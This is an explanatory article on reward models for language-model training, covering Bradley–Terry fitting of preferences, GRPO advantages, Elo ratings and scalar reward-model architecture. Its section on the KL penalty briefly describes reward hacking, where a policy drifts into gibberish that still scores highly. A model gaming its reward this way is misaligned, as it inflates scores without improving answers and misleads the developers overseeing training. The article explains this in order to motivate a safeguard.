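# Reward models that score text: language models that output a number directly, and modular systems that rank answers first

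## What is a reward model, and why must it return one number?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number representing how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The training makes a language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

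A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The input text is the prompt, x, and the model's reply is the answer, y. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trying things and collecting rewards. The system being trained is called the policy, which here is the language model. Because the model draws tokens at random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries, and training uses the differences between them.

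Language models are first trained to predict the next token of a web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so chatbot developers use human preferences to train a reward model that scores answers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning. One difference is that an environment such as a video game awards points by fixed rules.

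### The training loop

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied it to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations (about 13,000 prompts). The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to each of a larger set of prompts, about 33,000, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. For the last stage they used 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. From then on the reward model stood in for the contractors, and training ran in a loop:

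1. The policy writes one or more answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model gives each answer a number.
3. The algorithm subtracts a penalty if the policy has drifted from the model it started as.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with higher rewards become more probable and answers with lower rewards less so.

The penalty in step 3 compares two probabilities, the one that the current policy gives the answer and the one that the starting model gives it:

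$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)}$$

If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, that answer loses about 2.3β of its reward. The average logarithm of this likelihood ratio over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is called a KL penalty. Nathan Lambert and three co-authors explained in *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a December 2022 blog post for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, that without this penalty the policy can drift into gibberish that still earns a high reward. This is an instance of reward hacking, in which the reward rises without an improvement in quality.

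The loop worked well for InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from its largest version to those from GPT-3 85% of the time, though both models have 175 billion parameters. They also preferred answers from a version with only 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, not to human values in general.

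### Why the update takes a number

The aim of training is to raise the average reward of the policy's answers. Comments such as "clear, but too long" have no average. The requirement becomes more specific once one works out how the average changes as the policy's parameters change:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\,]$$

The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make answer y more probable. The reward multiplies this term, so its sign determines whether the policy moves towards or away from the answer, and its size determines how far. The formula therefore needs a single number for each answer. Knowing only that answer A is better than answer B gives a direction for the pair but no distance. Hugging Face called a scalar output "crucial" in this sense, since existing algorithms accept nothing else. This requirement comes from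 the algorithm and isn't evidence that human preferences are one-dimensional.

The raw reward makes a poor multiplier. If every reward happens to be positive, every sampled answer gets a push upwards, the bad ones included. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually earns on the prompt, and what remains is the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. That network is typically about as large as the policy and takes up a great deal of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, dropped it. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and lets the group supply its own baseline:

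$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the answer gets that advantage. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question in its training runs. It also moved the KL penalty from the reward to the training objective to avoid complicating the advantage calculation.

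Under this formula, adding ten to every reward in the group or doubling them all leaves the advantages unchanged, because only the relative spacing of the rewards matters. *DeepSeekMath* presents this as a good match for reward models, which developers usually train on comparisons between answers to the same question. If every answer in a group receives the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a weakness of GRPO and finds it most evident on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. A reward model that gave most answers the same score would cause the same problem.

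The formula works with a number from any source. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps the same advantage, leaves out the KL penalty and takes its rewards from a rule-based program that checks solutions to mathematics problems. Reward models are useful where no such program exists, as with advice, summaries or stories. *GOPO* (2026) addresses that setting and optimises the policy on ranked rewards, which suggests that researchers do not always trust the exact differences between a reward model's scores.

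### Uses for which an order is enough

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists two uses for reward models besides training a policy, which are selecting training data and choosing among answers once the language model is in use. In rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the language model on its own top-ranked answers. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers, and the user sees the one the reward model ranks highest. Both methods need only the order of the answers, not how much better one is than another.

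Ranking the answers to each prompt separately is not enough when choosing the best answers across prompts, which is an exception. Lambert works through a table of rewards for five prompts with four answers each. Taking the best answer to each prompt requires only the five separate rankings. Taking the five best answers overall gives a different selection, which includes two answers to the third prompt, scored 0.9 and 0.7, and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored 0.6. This selection requires comparing scores across prompts. Even a reward model's scores are a weak basis for that comparison if the people who supplied its training data only compared answers to the same prompt.

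### Why people compare answers and do not grade them

Although the algorithm takes numbers, developers mostly ask people to compare answers, having tried asking them for scores. People differ in their values and in how they use a scale, so their direct scores are, in Hugging Face's words, "uncalibrated and noisy". A strict grader may give a 3 to an answer that a lenient grader would give a 5, but both can still agree that it is better than another answer, and a comparison records that judgment. Scores also hide small differences, because two answers may each deserve a 3 out of 5 even though nearly everyone would pick the same one.

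Lambert says the common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information. A typical form shows two answers and a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie, and reduced each choice to a winner and a loser before training the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings and used contractors' grades from 1 to 7 to evaluate the finished models.

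Comparisons are noisy too. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices between two options. A winning answer is also only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Scores learned from comparisons therefore have no natural zero, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the scale until the contractors' own sample answers averaged 0.

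### Two designs

People supply comparisons, but the policy update takes numbers, so the reward model has to convert one into the other. In their 2022 post, Lambert and his co-authors named two ways to build it. It can be an end-to-end language model that reads the text and returns a number, or a modular system in which "a model ranks outputs, and the ranking is converted to reward".

The usual end-to-end design is the scalar reward model, a language model with a new output layer that returns one number instead of a next token. Developers fit it to human comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. In use, it judges pointwise, reading each answer on its own. Pairwise judging considers two answers together, and listwise judging considers several. In a modular system, the part that evaluates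 answers is called the judge, and it is often a language model that writes out its verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known pairwise instruction that tells the judge to read a question and two answers, explain itself briefly and end with A, B or a tie. A judge can also work pointwise. *RankBuffer* (2026), a paper on ranking-based rewards, includes baselines without ranking, in which the judge gives a score s and the system converts it to 2s/10 − 1, so that 10 becomes 1 and 0 becomes −1.

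Suppose the prompt is "Why does the sky appear blue?" and the policy writes four answers. Answer A explains briefly and correctly how air scatters short-wavelength light. Answer B is correct but rambling. Answer C is "Because it is daytime." Answer D claims that the sky reflects the sea.

A scalar reward model scores answers A, B, C and D separately, reading only the prompt and one answer each time and returning a number. A modular system like the one in *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a judge compare every pair of answers, six pairs in all. It then counts each answer's wins and multiplies the count by a constant. The scores and verdicts below are invented, but the advantages are calculated from them with the GRPO formula.

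| Answer | Scalar reward | Advantage | Wins | Advantage from wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brief and correct | 2.0 | 1.18 | 3 | 1.34 |
| B, correct but rambling | 1.0 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.45 |
| C, barely an answer | 0.5 | 0.00 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D, false | −1.5 | −1.57 | 0 | −1.34 |

Both designs put the answers in the same order, but the policy learns slightly different things from them. The scalar model scored D far below the rest, so nearly all of the downward push falls on D and almost none on C. Counting wins spaces the four answers evenly, so C is pushed down as well. The designs also differ in whether a reward depends on the other answers. A's scalar reward is 2.0 whatever else the policy wrote, and the other answers matter only when GRPO computes the advantage. A's win count depends on B, C and D, so A has three wins here but might have had none against three stronger answers.

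### Two places for a ranking

The word "ranking" refers to different events in descriptions of the two designs. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. Each ranking gave a set of pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine, which served as training labels for a scalar reward model. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward model scored each answer by itself, without ranking.

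In Wang and colleagues' system, a machine judge ranks the policy's new answers at every training step, and the system computes the reward from that ranking. They justify this by arguing that generative reward models, which write their judgements as text, are better at comparing answers than at scoring them.

The two are easy to confuse in the 2022 post. Besides the sentence on modular systems, the post describes a process in which people compare answers head to head and an Elo system (the rating method used in chess) turns the results into a ranking. The ranking is then normalised into a scalar signal for training. That passage is about human labels, although it sounds much like the modular design. The difference matters when a judgement is wrong. A contractor's bad ranking is one label among many thousands, so fitting the reward model can average it out, whereas a judge's wrong verdict at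 scoring time goes straight into the rewards for that group.

A modular system can include rankings by both people and the judge. Wang and colleagues describe training generative reward models on pairs labeled with human preferences, so people compare answers before training starts, and the judge compares them at every step after that.

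## How do comparisons between answers yield numerical scores?

Statisticians turn comparisons into scores by assuming that each answer has a hidden score, then choosing the scores that make the actual comparison results most probable. They calculate the probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo devised in the 1920s to rate chess players and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. For reward models, people supply the comparisons as training labels before the reward model scores anything.

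### From strengths to score differences

Give each answer a strength p, which can be any positive number. The model sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three comparisons in four. Its odds, the expected number of wins per loss, are 3 to 1, the ratio of the strengths. Doubling both strengths leaves the odds the same.

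Strengths must be positive, whereas the output layer of a language model can produce any number. It is therefore usual to write each strength as an exponential, p = e^r, and to call r the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The function σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1.10 gives 75% and a difference of 2.20 gives 90%. The score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds.

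Other curves would also turn a difference in scores into a probability, so this one needs a justification. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect about two dozen justifications in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. One of the simplest, which they trace to a 1955 paper by Good, is that odds should multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 9 to 1. Real preferences can break this rule, but those that obey it let each answer be placed on a line at its score, because multiplying odds means adding log-odds.

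### Fitting the scores

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the answer that won, y_w, and the answer that lost, y_l. Multiplying the model's probabilities for all the observed results gives the probability of the whole dataset, and maximum likelihood means choosing the scores that make this product as large as possible. It is easier to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and to reverse the sign so that lower is better:

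$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. A reward model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.69 on that pair. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points higher. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong result. That probability is 0.12 when the winner is 2 points ahead and 0.88 when it is 2 points behind, so most of the learning comes from pairs the model gets wrong.

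When there are only a few competitors, one can fit a separate score to each. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, works this way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a count of 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 for each model. Reward modelling usually has far fewer comparisons per answer, with only N/2 comparisons for N answers, so each answer appears once.

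Fitting a separate score to each answer would fail on such data, because an answer with one win and no losses fits better the higher its score goes, without limit. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the best-fitting scores are finite if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. Reward models avoid this problem by using one network to compute every score from the text. The network can learn from thousands of pairs what winning answers have in common, then score an answer that has never been compared with another. Sun and colleagues proved that the score differences from such a network converge to the true differences as comparisons accumulate. Their proof assumes that true scores exist and vary smoothly with the text. It covers a network that takes fixed numerical summaries of the text (embeddings) as input, which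 is simpler than retraining a whole language model.

### A fit that works and a fit that has to compromise

In a new set of invented results for the question about the blue sky, answer A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, B beats C in 3 of 4, and A beats C in 9 of 10. The odds are 3, 3 and 9 to 1, and the model can match all three results exactly because 3 × 3 = 9. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so if we set B's score to 0, A scores 1.10 and C scores −1.10.

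If A beats C in only 6 of 10 comparisons, the observed odds are 1.5 to 1, but the first two results imply odds of 9 to 1. No three scores can match all the results, and the best fit is 0.34 for A, 0 for B and −0.34 for C.

| Comparison | First results | Fitted chance | Second results | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 3 of 4 | 75% | 3 of 4 | 59% |
| B beats C | 3 of 4 | 75% | 3 of 4 | 59% |
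| A beats C | 9 of 10 | 90% | 6 of 10 | 67% |

The second fit matches each item's total number of wins, though it doesn't match the results for any pair. A won nine comparisons, and the fitted probabilities give it nine expected wins, 2.34 against B and 6.66 against C. The totals match in any Bradley–Terry fit with a separate score for each item, because the loss is lowest exactly when each item's expected and actual wins agree. More data on a pair pulls the fit closer to that pair's results. If A and C had met 1,000 times, with A again winning 60%, the scores would be 0.20 for A, 0 for B and −0.20 for C. The fitted chance of A beating C would be almost exactly 60%, while the chance of A beating B would drop to 55%.

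*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that an exact fit exists if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In the first set of results, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 1.10 + 1.10 − 2.20 = 0. In the second, they add up to 1.10 + 1.10 − 0.41 = 1.79, so no exact fit exists.

Failing the test on a small sample is weak evidence against the model. Even if the model were true, 18 comparisons would produce a misfit at least as large as the second one more than a quarter of the time. Passing the test doesn't show that the scores measure quality either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that a habitual preference for familiar formats or concise answers can fit Bradley–Terry scores perfectly.

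### Why scores for different prompts share no zero point

Putting B at zero was an arbitrary choice. Scores of 101.10, 100 and 98.90 would give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Doubling all the scores would change those differences, turning a 75% chance into a 90% chance.

*From Approximation to Emergence* proves that adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward r(x,y) leaves every preference probability unchanged, so each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model could score every answer about the sky around 0 and every answer about cooking pasta around 100, and its loss would be the same as if it had shifted both sets of scores to around 0. In practice, the constants come from the network's shared parameters rather than from people's preferences.

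Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of the InstructGPT reward model's scores by the same amount to give it a zero point, but that doesn't solve this problem because it leaves the offsets between prompts unchanged. The offsets are harmless in GRPO training because they cancel within each group, but they matter when choosing the best answers across prompts.

Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues also recommend it because two answers that one language model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes the label nearly random. In one worked case, annotators label only about 67% of such pairs correctly when quality varies little, and 84% when the variance is ten times as large. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In the experiments, cross-prompt labels produced better reward models,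 most clearly when the two answers to each prompt were close in quality.

The annotators in these experiments were simulated, though. An existing reward model scored the answers, and the researchers added random errors to its choices. This method can compare any two answers, even if their prompts are unrelated, but a person may have no clear preference between a pasta recipe and an explanation of the sky.

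### Elo ratings and Thurstone's model

The Elo system estimates the same kind of score one comparison at a time. It gives each competitor a rating R and predicts A's chance of beating B as

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a score difference of 1 equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. The gap of 1.10 between A and B in the exact fit comes to about 191 points. After each comparison, A's rating changes by

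$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K = 32 and equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points, while an upset win over a much stronger competitor earns nearly 32.

The term in brackets is the actual result minus the predicted one, the same error used to fit the Bradley–Terry model. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) therefore describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry likelihood with a fixed step size, so each comparison moves the ratings a little in the direction that would have made its result more probable.

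Elo processes results one at a time, so their order affects the ratings. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and A wins three of four comparisons, with K = 32. A ends 48 points ahead if the loss comes last and 63 points ahead if it comes first. Both leads are far below 191 because four updates of this size are too few to reach it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) deals with this uncertainty by drawing 1,000 random samples from the record of comparisons, recomputing the ratings for each, and reporting the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

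*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) shows that, if ratings don't grow too fast, Elo's predicted win rates become correct on average for competitors that appear often enough, even when an adversary chooses the matches. Elo therefore suits chess federations and public leaderboards, where results keep arriving. A fixed set of human labels has no natural order, so fitting all the comparisons together makes better use of it. Elo can also rate the policy's new answers at scoring time, using a judge's verdicts.

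Elo originally assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a Gaussian bell curve. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed the same idea for human judgement in 1927. In his model, a person perceives the quality of each answer with some random error and prefers whichever seems better at that moment. With Gaussian errors, and scores in units of the standard deviation of the difference between two errors, the probability becomes

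$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi(r_A - r_B)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Sun and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry follows from the same story if the errors have a slightly lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, in place of the Gaussian.

The choice between Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry makes little difference for close comparisons. If A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C equally often, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 91% of the time, compared with 90% under Bradley–Terry. The predictions differ more when the gaps are large. For two answers separated by four of these 75% steps, Bradley–Terry predicts that the weaker answer will win about once in 82 comparisons, and Thurstone's model about once in 290. Hamilton and colleagues report that in practice the two fits are usually very similar, and Bradley–Terry has the simpler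 formulas.

In Sun and colleagues' version of the derivation, each annotator has a fixed opinion, and the error comes from which annotator gives the label. If A wins 75% of comparisons, that would mean a quarter of people consistently prefer B. The same formula also describes people who all favour A but sometimes choose B. The scores are the same in both cases, although a developer might want to treat a minority taste differently from a careless label.

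### From whole rankings to pairs

A person who ranks K answers supplies K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, because each answer forms a pair with the K − 1 others and counting this way includes every pair twice. InstructGPT's rankings therefore gave 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. In a ranking of nine, every answer appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model could receive eight separate updates from the same answer, and it overfitted within a single pass through the data, learning the particular examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch and averaging their losses:

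$$L_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The method also saved computation, because the reward model processed each of the nine answers only once and the 36 differences were then simple subtractions. Processing the pairs separately would have required 36 passes. The method also improved accuracy on held-out data. Lambert adds in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, that averaging stops prompts with long rankings from dominating the loss.

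The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as one event and doesn't split it into pairs. It imagines a person choosing the best answer from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of choosing an answer is its share of the total remaining strength. Numbering the answers from first to last place gives

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k} + e^{r_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}}$$

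With two answers, the Plackett–Luce model reduces to Bradley–Terry. In the exact three-answer fit, answers A, B and C have strengths of 3, 1 and 1/3. A has a 69% chance of coming first, and B then has a 75% chance of beating C, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 52%.

Treating the ranking as three independent pairs gives 75% × 75% × 90%, or 51%. The numbers are close here, but the pairwise calculation also gives an 11% probability to circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. A ranking can't contain a circle, so the pairwise loss treats dependent results as if they were independent. Developers have used both methods. Lambert cites Starling, an early openly available RLHF project, as an example of training with the Plackett–Luce loss.

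### Ties and strong preferences

The Bradley–Terry formula divides all the probability between two outcomes, leaving none for a tie. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties from their training data. This is simple, but it discards the information that two answers were equally good. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a language model that searches the web to answer questions, used ties as half a win for each side:

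$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training moves them closer together. A third option is to give ties their own probability, which requires data with ties marked. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) obtained tie labels by asking the language models Llama and Qwen whether two answers were equally good.

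A label that records only which answer won also doesn't show how strongly the person preferred it. Repeated comparisons give some information about strength, since 9 wins in 10 imply a larger gap than 3 in 4, but most answer pairs in a reward model's training data get only one label. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that knowing the strength of preferences can help rank answers that nobody has compared. If people strongly prefer A to C and only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C.

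Some datasets record strength directly. The *WebGPT* comparisons have a number from −1 to 1, but apart from the ties, its reward model used only the sign. The developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, used the size too, by subtracting a margin m from the score difference:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

In Lambert's example, the winner is graded 5 and the loser 2, so the margin is 3. The winner's score must then exceed the loser's by 3 points before the loss falls to 0.69, the loss for equal scores without a margin. This pushes scores further apart when one answer is strongly preferred. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements as its models grew.

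Stated confidence can also be hard to interpret. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) trained reward models on comparisons of summaries and grouped their accuracy by the annotators' recorded confidence. The largest predicted the preferred summary 76.5% of the time at the highest confidence level, 9, but 79.5% of the time at the lowest, 1. The paper doesn't explain why. The two ends of the scale may have meant certainty that one summary or the other was better, in which case both would mark easy comparisons.

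Kaufmann and colleagues try to infer preference strength from response times. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are quicker than others, so the method sorts each annotator's comparisons separately, from fastest to slowest. It then applies the Plackett–Luce formula to this ranking, so that faster choices get larger score differences. In a group with only one comparison, the loss becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. On artificial data, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match Bradley–Terry's performance, and shuffling the response times removed the benefit. These response times came from formulas that linked them to preference strength, so real annotators could provide a weaker signal.

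### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether reward models need Bradley–Terry's probabilities. Best-of-n sampling only needs the answers in the right order, and any increasing function of the true score gives the same order. Predicting the order is also easier than predicting how often each answer would win.

A model can provably learn the order of answers from imperfect labels, assuming that annotators never do worse than chance and become more reliable as the true gap between two answers grows. Under these assumptions, a model that agrees closely enough with the annotators' choices will also order most pairs by their true quality. Bradley–Terry is one way to reach such agreement, but the guarantee doesn't depend on its particular curve.

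However, the guarantee requires a model to match more than 85% of the labels. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they judged independently, no model could match more than about 84% of their labels, so the guarantee would not apply to data like theirs.

Sun and colleagues instead propose a plain classifier that takes one answer at a time, with its prompt, and predicts whether that answer won its comparison. The log-odds of the prediction serve as the score. Training doesn't link the two answers in a pair, so developers can use almost any standard classification program, including ones based on decision trees. The drawback is that the classifier doesn't account for the quality of the other answer, so a mediocre answer that beat a terrible one counts as a winner. The method relies on such cases averaging out over many pairs.

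The researchers tested both methods in more than 12,000 runs, using answers from six language models and simulated annotators with error rates between 5% and 38%. Each reward model chose the best of 500 answers to a prompt, and a stronger reward model scored the choices. The classifiers generally did better, and their results fell less as the labels got worse. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Judging by how often the contractors agreed, human labels probably contain more errors than that, which favours the classifiers. But the test used small models on top of fixed embeddings, so the results may not apply to reward models that retrain a whole language model.

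It also tested selection, not reinforcement learning. With GRPO, two reward models that rank answers in the same order can still train the policy differently. For example, scores of 1.10, 0 and −1.10 give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Replacing each score with its exponential gives 3, 1 and 0.33, which preserves the order but changes the advantages to 1.37, −0.39 and −0.98. Best-of-n sampling would choose the top answer either way, but the policy update would now make the middle answer less probable instead of giving it no push in either direction.

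## How is a language model made to output a score directly?

Developers make a scalar reward model by replacing a language model's next-token layer with one that outputs a single number. They use rankings only as training labels.

### From text to score

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that keep a list of numbers for each token and revise it from layer to layer. The list that leaves the last layer is the token's hidden state. A scalar reward model scores an answer in five steps:

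1. It joins the prompt and the answer into one text that ends with an end-of-text token.
2. It runs the transformer over the whole text once.
3. It takes the hidden state h at the last real token.
4. It multiplies each number in h by the matching number in a learned vector w.
5. It adds up the products, and the sum is the score.

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

Only the last token's hidden state reflects the complete answer, because each hidden state can use only its own token and those before it. Programs process many texts together and pad the shorter ones with blanks, so the score has to come from the last real token. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other tokens during both training and use. The reward model is therefore not directly trained to score unfinished answers.

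In a model with 8 billion parameters, h typically has 4,096 numbers, so the new layer adds only 4,096 weights. Scoring a text is also faster than writing it, because the reward model processes the whole text in one pass, whereas the policy needs a pass for every token it writes.

### One training step

For the question about the blue sky, suppose the hidden states have only three numbers and w is (1.0, 0.4, −0.5). The correct answer, A, has the hidden state (0.5, 1.0, −0.2), so its score is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0. The false answer, D, has the hidden state (1.2, 0.5, 0.0), so its score is 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4.

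A person preferred A, so the reward model has the pair in the wrong order. Under the Bradley–Terry formula it gave A a 40% chance of winning, and its loss is 0.91. The gradient of the loss is −0.60 for A's score and +0.60 for D's. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes A's score up and D's score down with equal force. For the vector w, this means adding a multiple of the difference between the two hidden states:

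$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \cdot 0.60 \cdot (h_A - h_D)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.5, one step has these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| w | (1.00, 0.40, −0.50) | (0.79, 0.55, −0.56) |
| Score of A | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Score of D | 1.40 | 1.22 |
| Predicted chance that A wins | 40% | 46% |
| Loss | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The first weight fell because D's hidden state had the larger first number. In practice, developers usually train the transformer as well, so the hidden states also change. The steps are also much smaller in practice. The learning rate for the scalar reward model in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) is 0.00001.

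Developers can train only the new layer and leave the transformer's weights unchanged. This takes much less compute than training the whole model, but the reward model can then use only distinctions that its hidden states already contain. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained this way on 700,000 preferences as simple but competitive.

The factor 0.60 is the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong result. The gradient is largest for pairs where the model's scores contradict the label, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as largest for pairs with similar scores. This helps correct the model's mistakes, but it does harm when a label is wrong, because the mislabelled pair then changes the model more than most correctly labelled pairs do.

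### Where the design came from

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used this design in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They added a scalar output layer to the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 and trained it on data in which people had chosen the best of four answers. A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained larger reward models on about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. InstructGPT extended the approach from summaries to general instructions.

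Collecting human labels was expensive, so researchers at Anthropic first trained reward models on free comparisons built from public websites. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced this stage, called preference-model pretraining, which comes between ordinary pretraining and training on human labels. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, for example, an answer with more votes was treated as better than one with fewer. After learning from these rough comparisons, a reward model needed fewer human labels to reach a given accuracy. Anthropic used the same stage in 2022 for the reward models behind its helpful and harmless assistant, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters.

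### Starting model and size

A reward model inherits its knowledge from the language model it starts as. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a family of reward models on the same 26 million pairs, starting from different language models. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks and the version based on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3%, though the two are about the same size. Each benchmark is a set of prompts with better and worse answers, and the score is mostly the share of cases in which the reward model scores the better answer higher.

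In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found differences even between starting models from the same family. They also report that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, because training results can be much worse otherwise.

Larger reward models are generally more accurate. The Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged 70.9% with 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2% with 1.7 billion, 77.8% with 4 billion and 79.3% with 8 billion. But the reward model must score every sampled answer, so a large one slows the whole training loop. Liu and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because of cost, though they acknowledged that 70 billion would do better.

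The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, and its reward model had 6 billion. Ouyang and colleagues chose the smaller reward model to save computation and because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Recognising a better answer may also be easier than writing one, but these results don't show how small a reward model can safely be.

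### Epochs, centring and margins

Lambert says that most developers train a reward model for only one epoch, or one pass through the training data, because a second pass lets the model memorise particular pairs. Malik and colleagues found that more than one epoch can help, so one epoch is a default that a developer can test by checking accuracy on pairs held out from training.

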